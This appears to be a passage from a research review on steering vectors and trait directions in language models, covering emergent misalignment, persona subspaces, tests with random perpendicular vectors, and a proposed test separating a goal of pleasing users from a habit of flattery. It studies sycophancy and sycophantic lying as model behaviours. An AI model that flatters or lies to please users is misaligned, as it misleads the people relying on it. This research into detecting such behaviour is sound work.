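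The direction that changes a trait may also differ from the one that best predicts it. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the ends of prompts and measured how the evilness of the answers changed. Readings from the usual misalignment direction correlated with evilness at 0.34, −0.06 and 0.69 in three models. A probe fitted to predict evilness scores from the base model's activations did better, with correlations of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.75.

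*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a persona subspace from the activations eliminated misalignment, but removing the same subspace from the weight gradient did not. Blocking weight changes along a trait's directions during training may therefore fail to prevent the trait.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Algebra shows that many steering vectors can have the same effect, but not how different those vectors are in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this by adding each of 50 random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector. They treated a difference below 0.2 standard deviations in the trait score as negligible. The difference stayed below that limit for most traits, but averaged 0.27 to 0.29 for sentiment and 0.24 for politeness in the Llama model.

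This test is weaker when the original steering vector is long, because the added vectors had length 1 while the steering vectors kept their measured lengths. If a steering vector has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only about 11°, so we would expect the original and the sum to have similar effects. A stronger test would add perpendicular vectors as long as the original.

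Their comparison of differences of averages with principal components does not have this problem. The sentiment pair mentioned earlier was the extreme case, but the cosines were at most 0.32 across all traits and models, and trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. Successful steering is therefore little evidence that a vector matches the model's own writing direction.

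Adding a fixed vector may also be the wrong way to change a trait. Lee and colleagues list studies in which models such as GPT-J and Llama 3 8B represent numbers along a spiral. No single vector moves every point on a spiral to the next one. If the strength of a trait followed a similar curve, a steering vector could work at one strength and fail at another, even if the model represented the trait precisely.

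### From a trait to a goal

A sycophancy vector might strengthen the model's aim of pleasing the user, make the model believe the user is right, or make agreeable phrases more likely. All three would raise the same sycophancy score.

Ying and colleagues' sycophantic lying data help address the second possibility, because the model had already given a different answer when no user had stated an opinion. A probe trained on these data could detect the change of answer. But the user also claimed expertise, so the model might have been persuaded, and the probe might be detecting deference to an expert rather than an aim to please.

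To distinguish a goal from a habit, we need situations where the same goal requires different behaviour. Suppose a user says they want harsh criticism and that praise will annoy them. Strengthening the goal of pleasing them should make the model more critical, whereas strengthening a habit of flattery should make it less critical. If the same vector increased praise for users who want praise and criticism for users who want criticism, that would be much better evidence of a goal than a higher sycophancy score.
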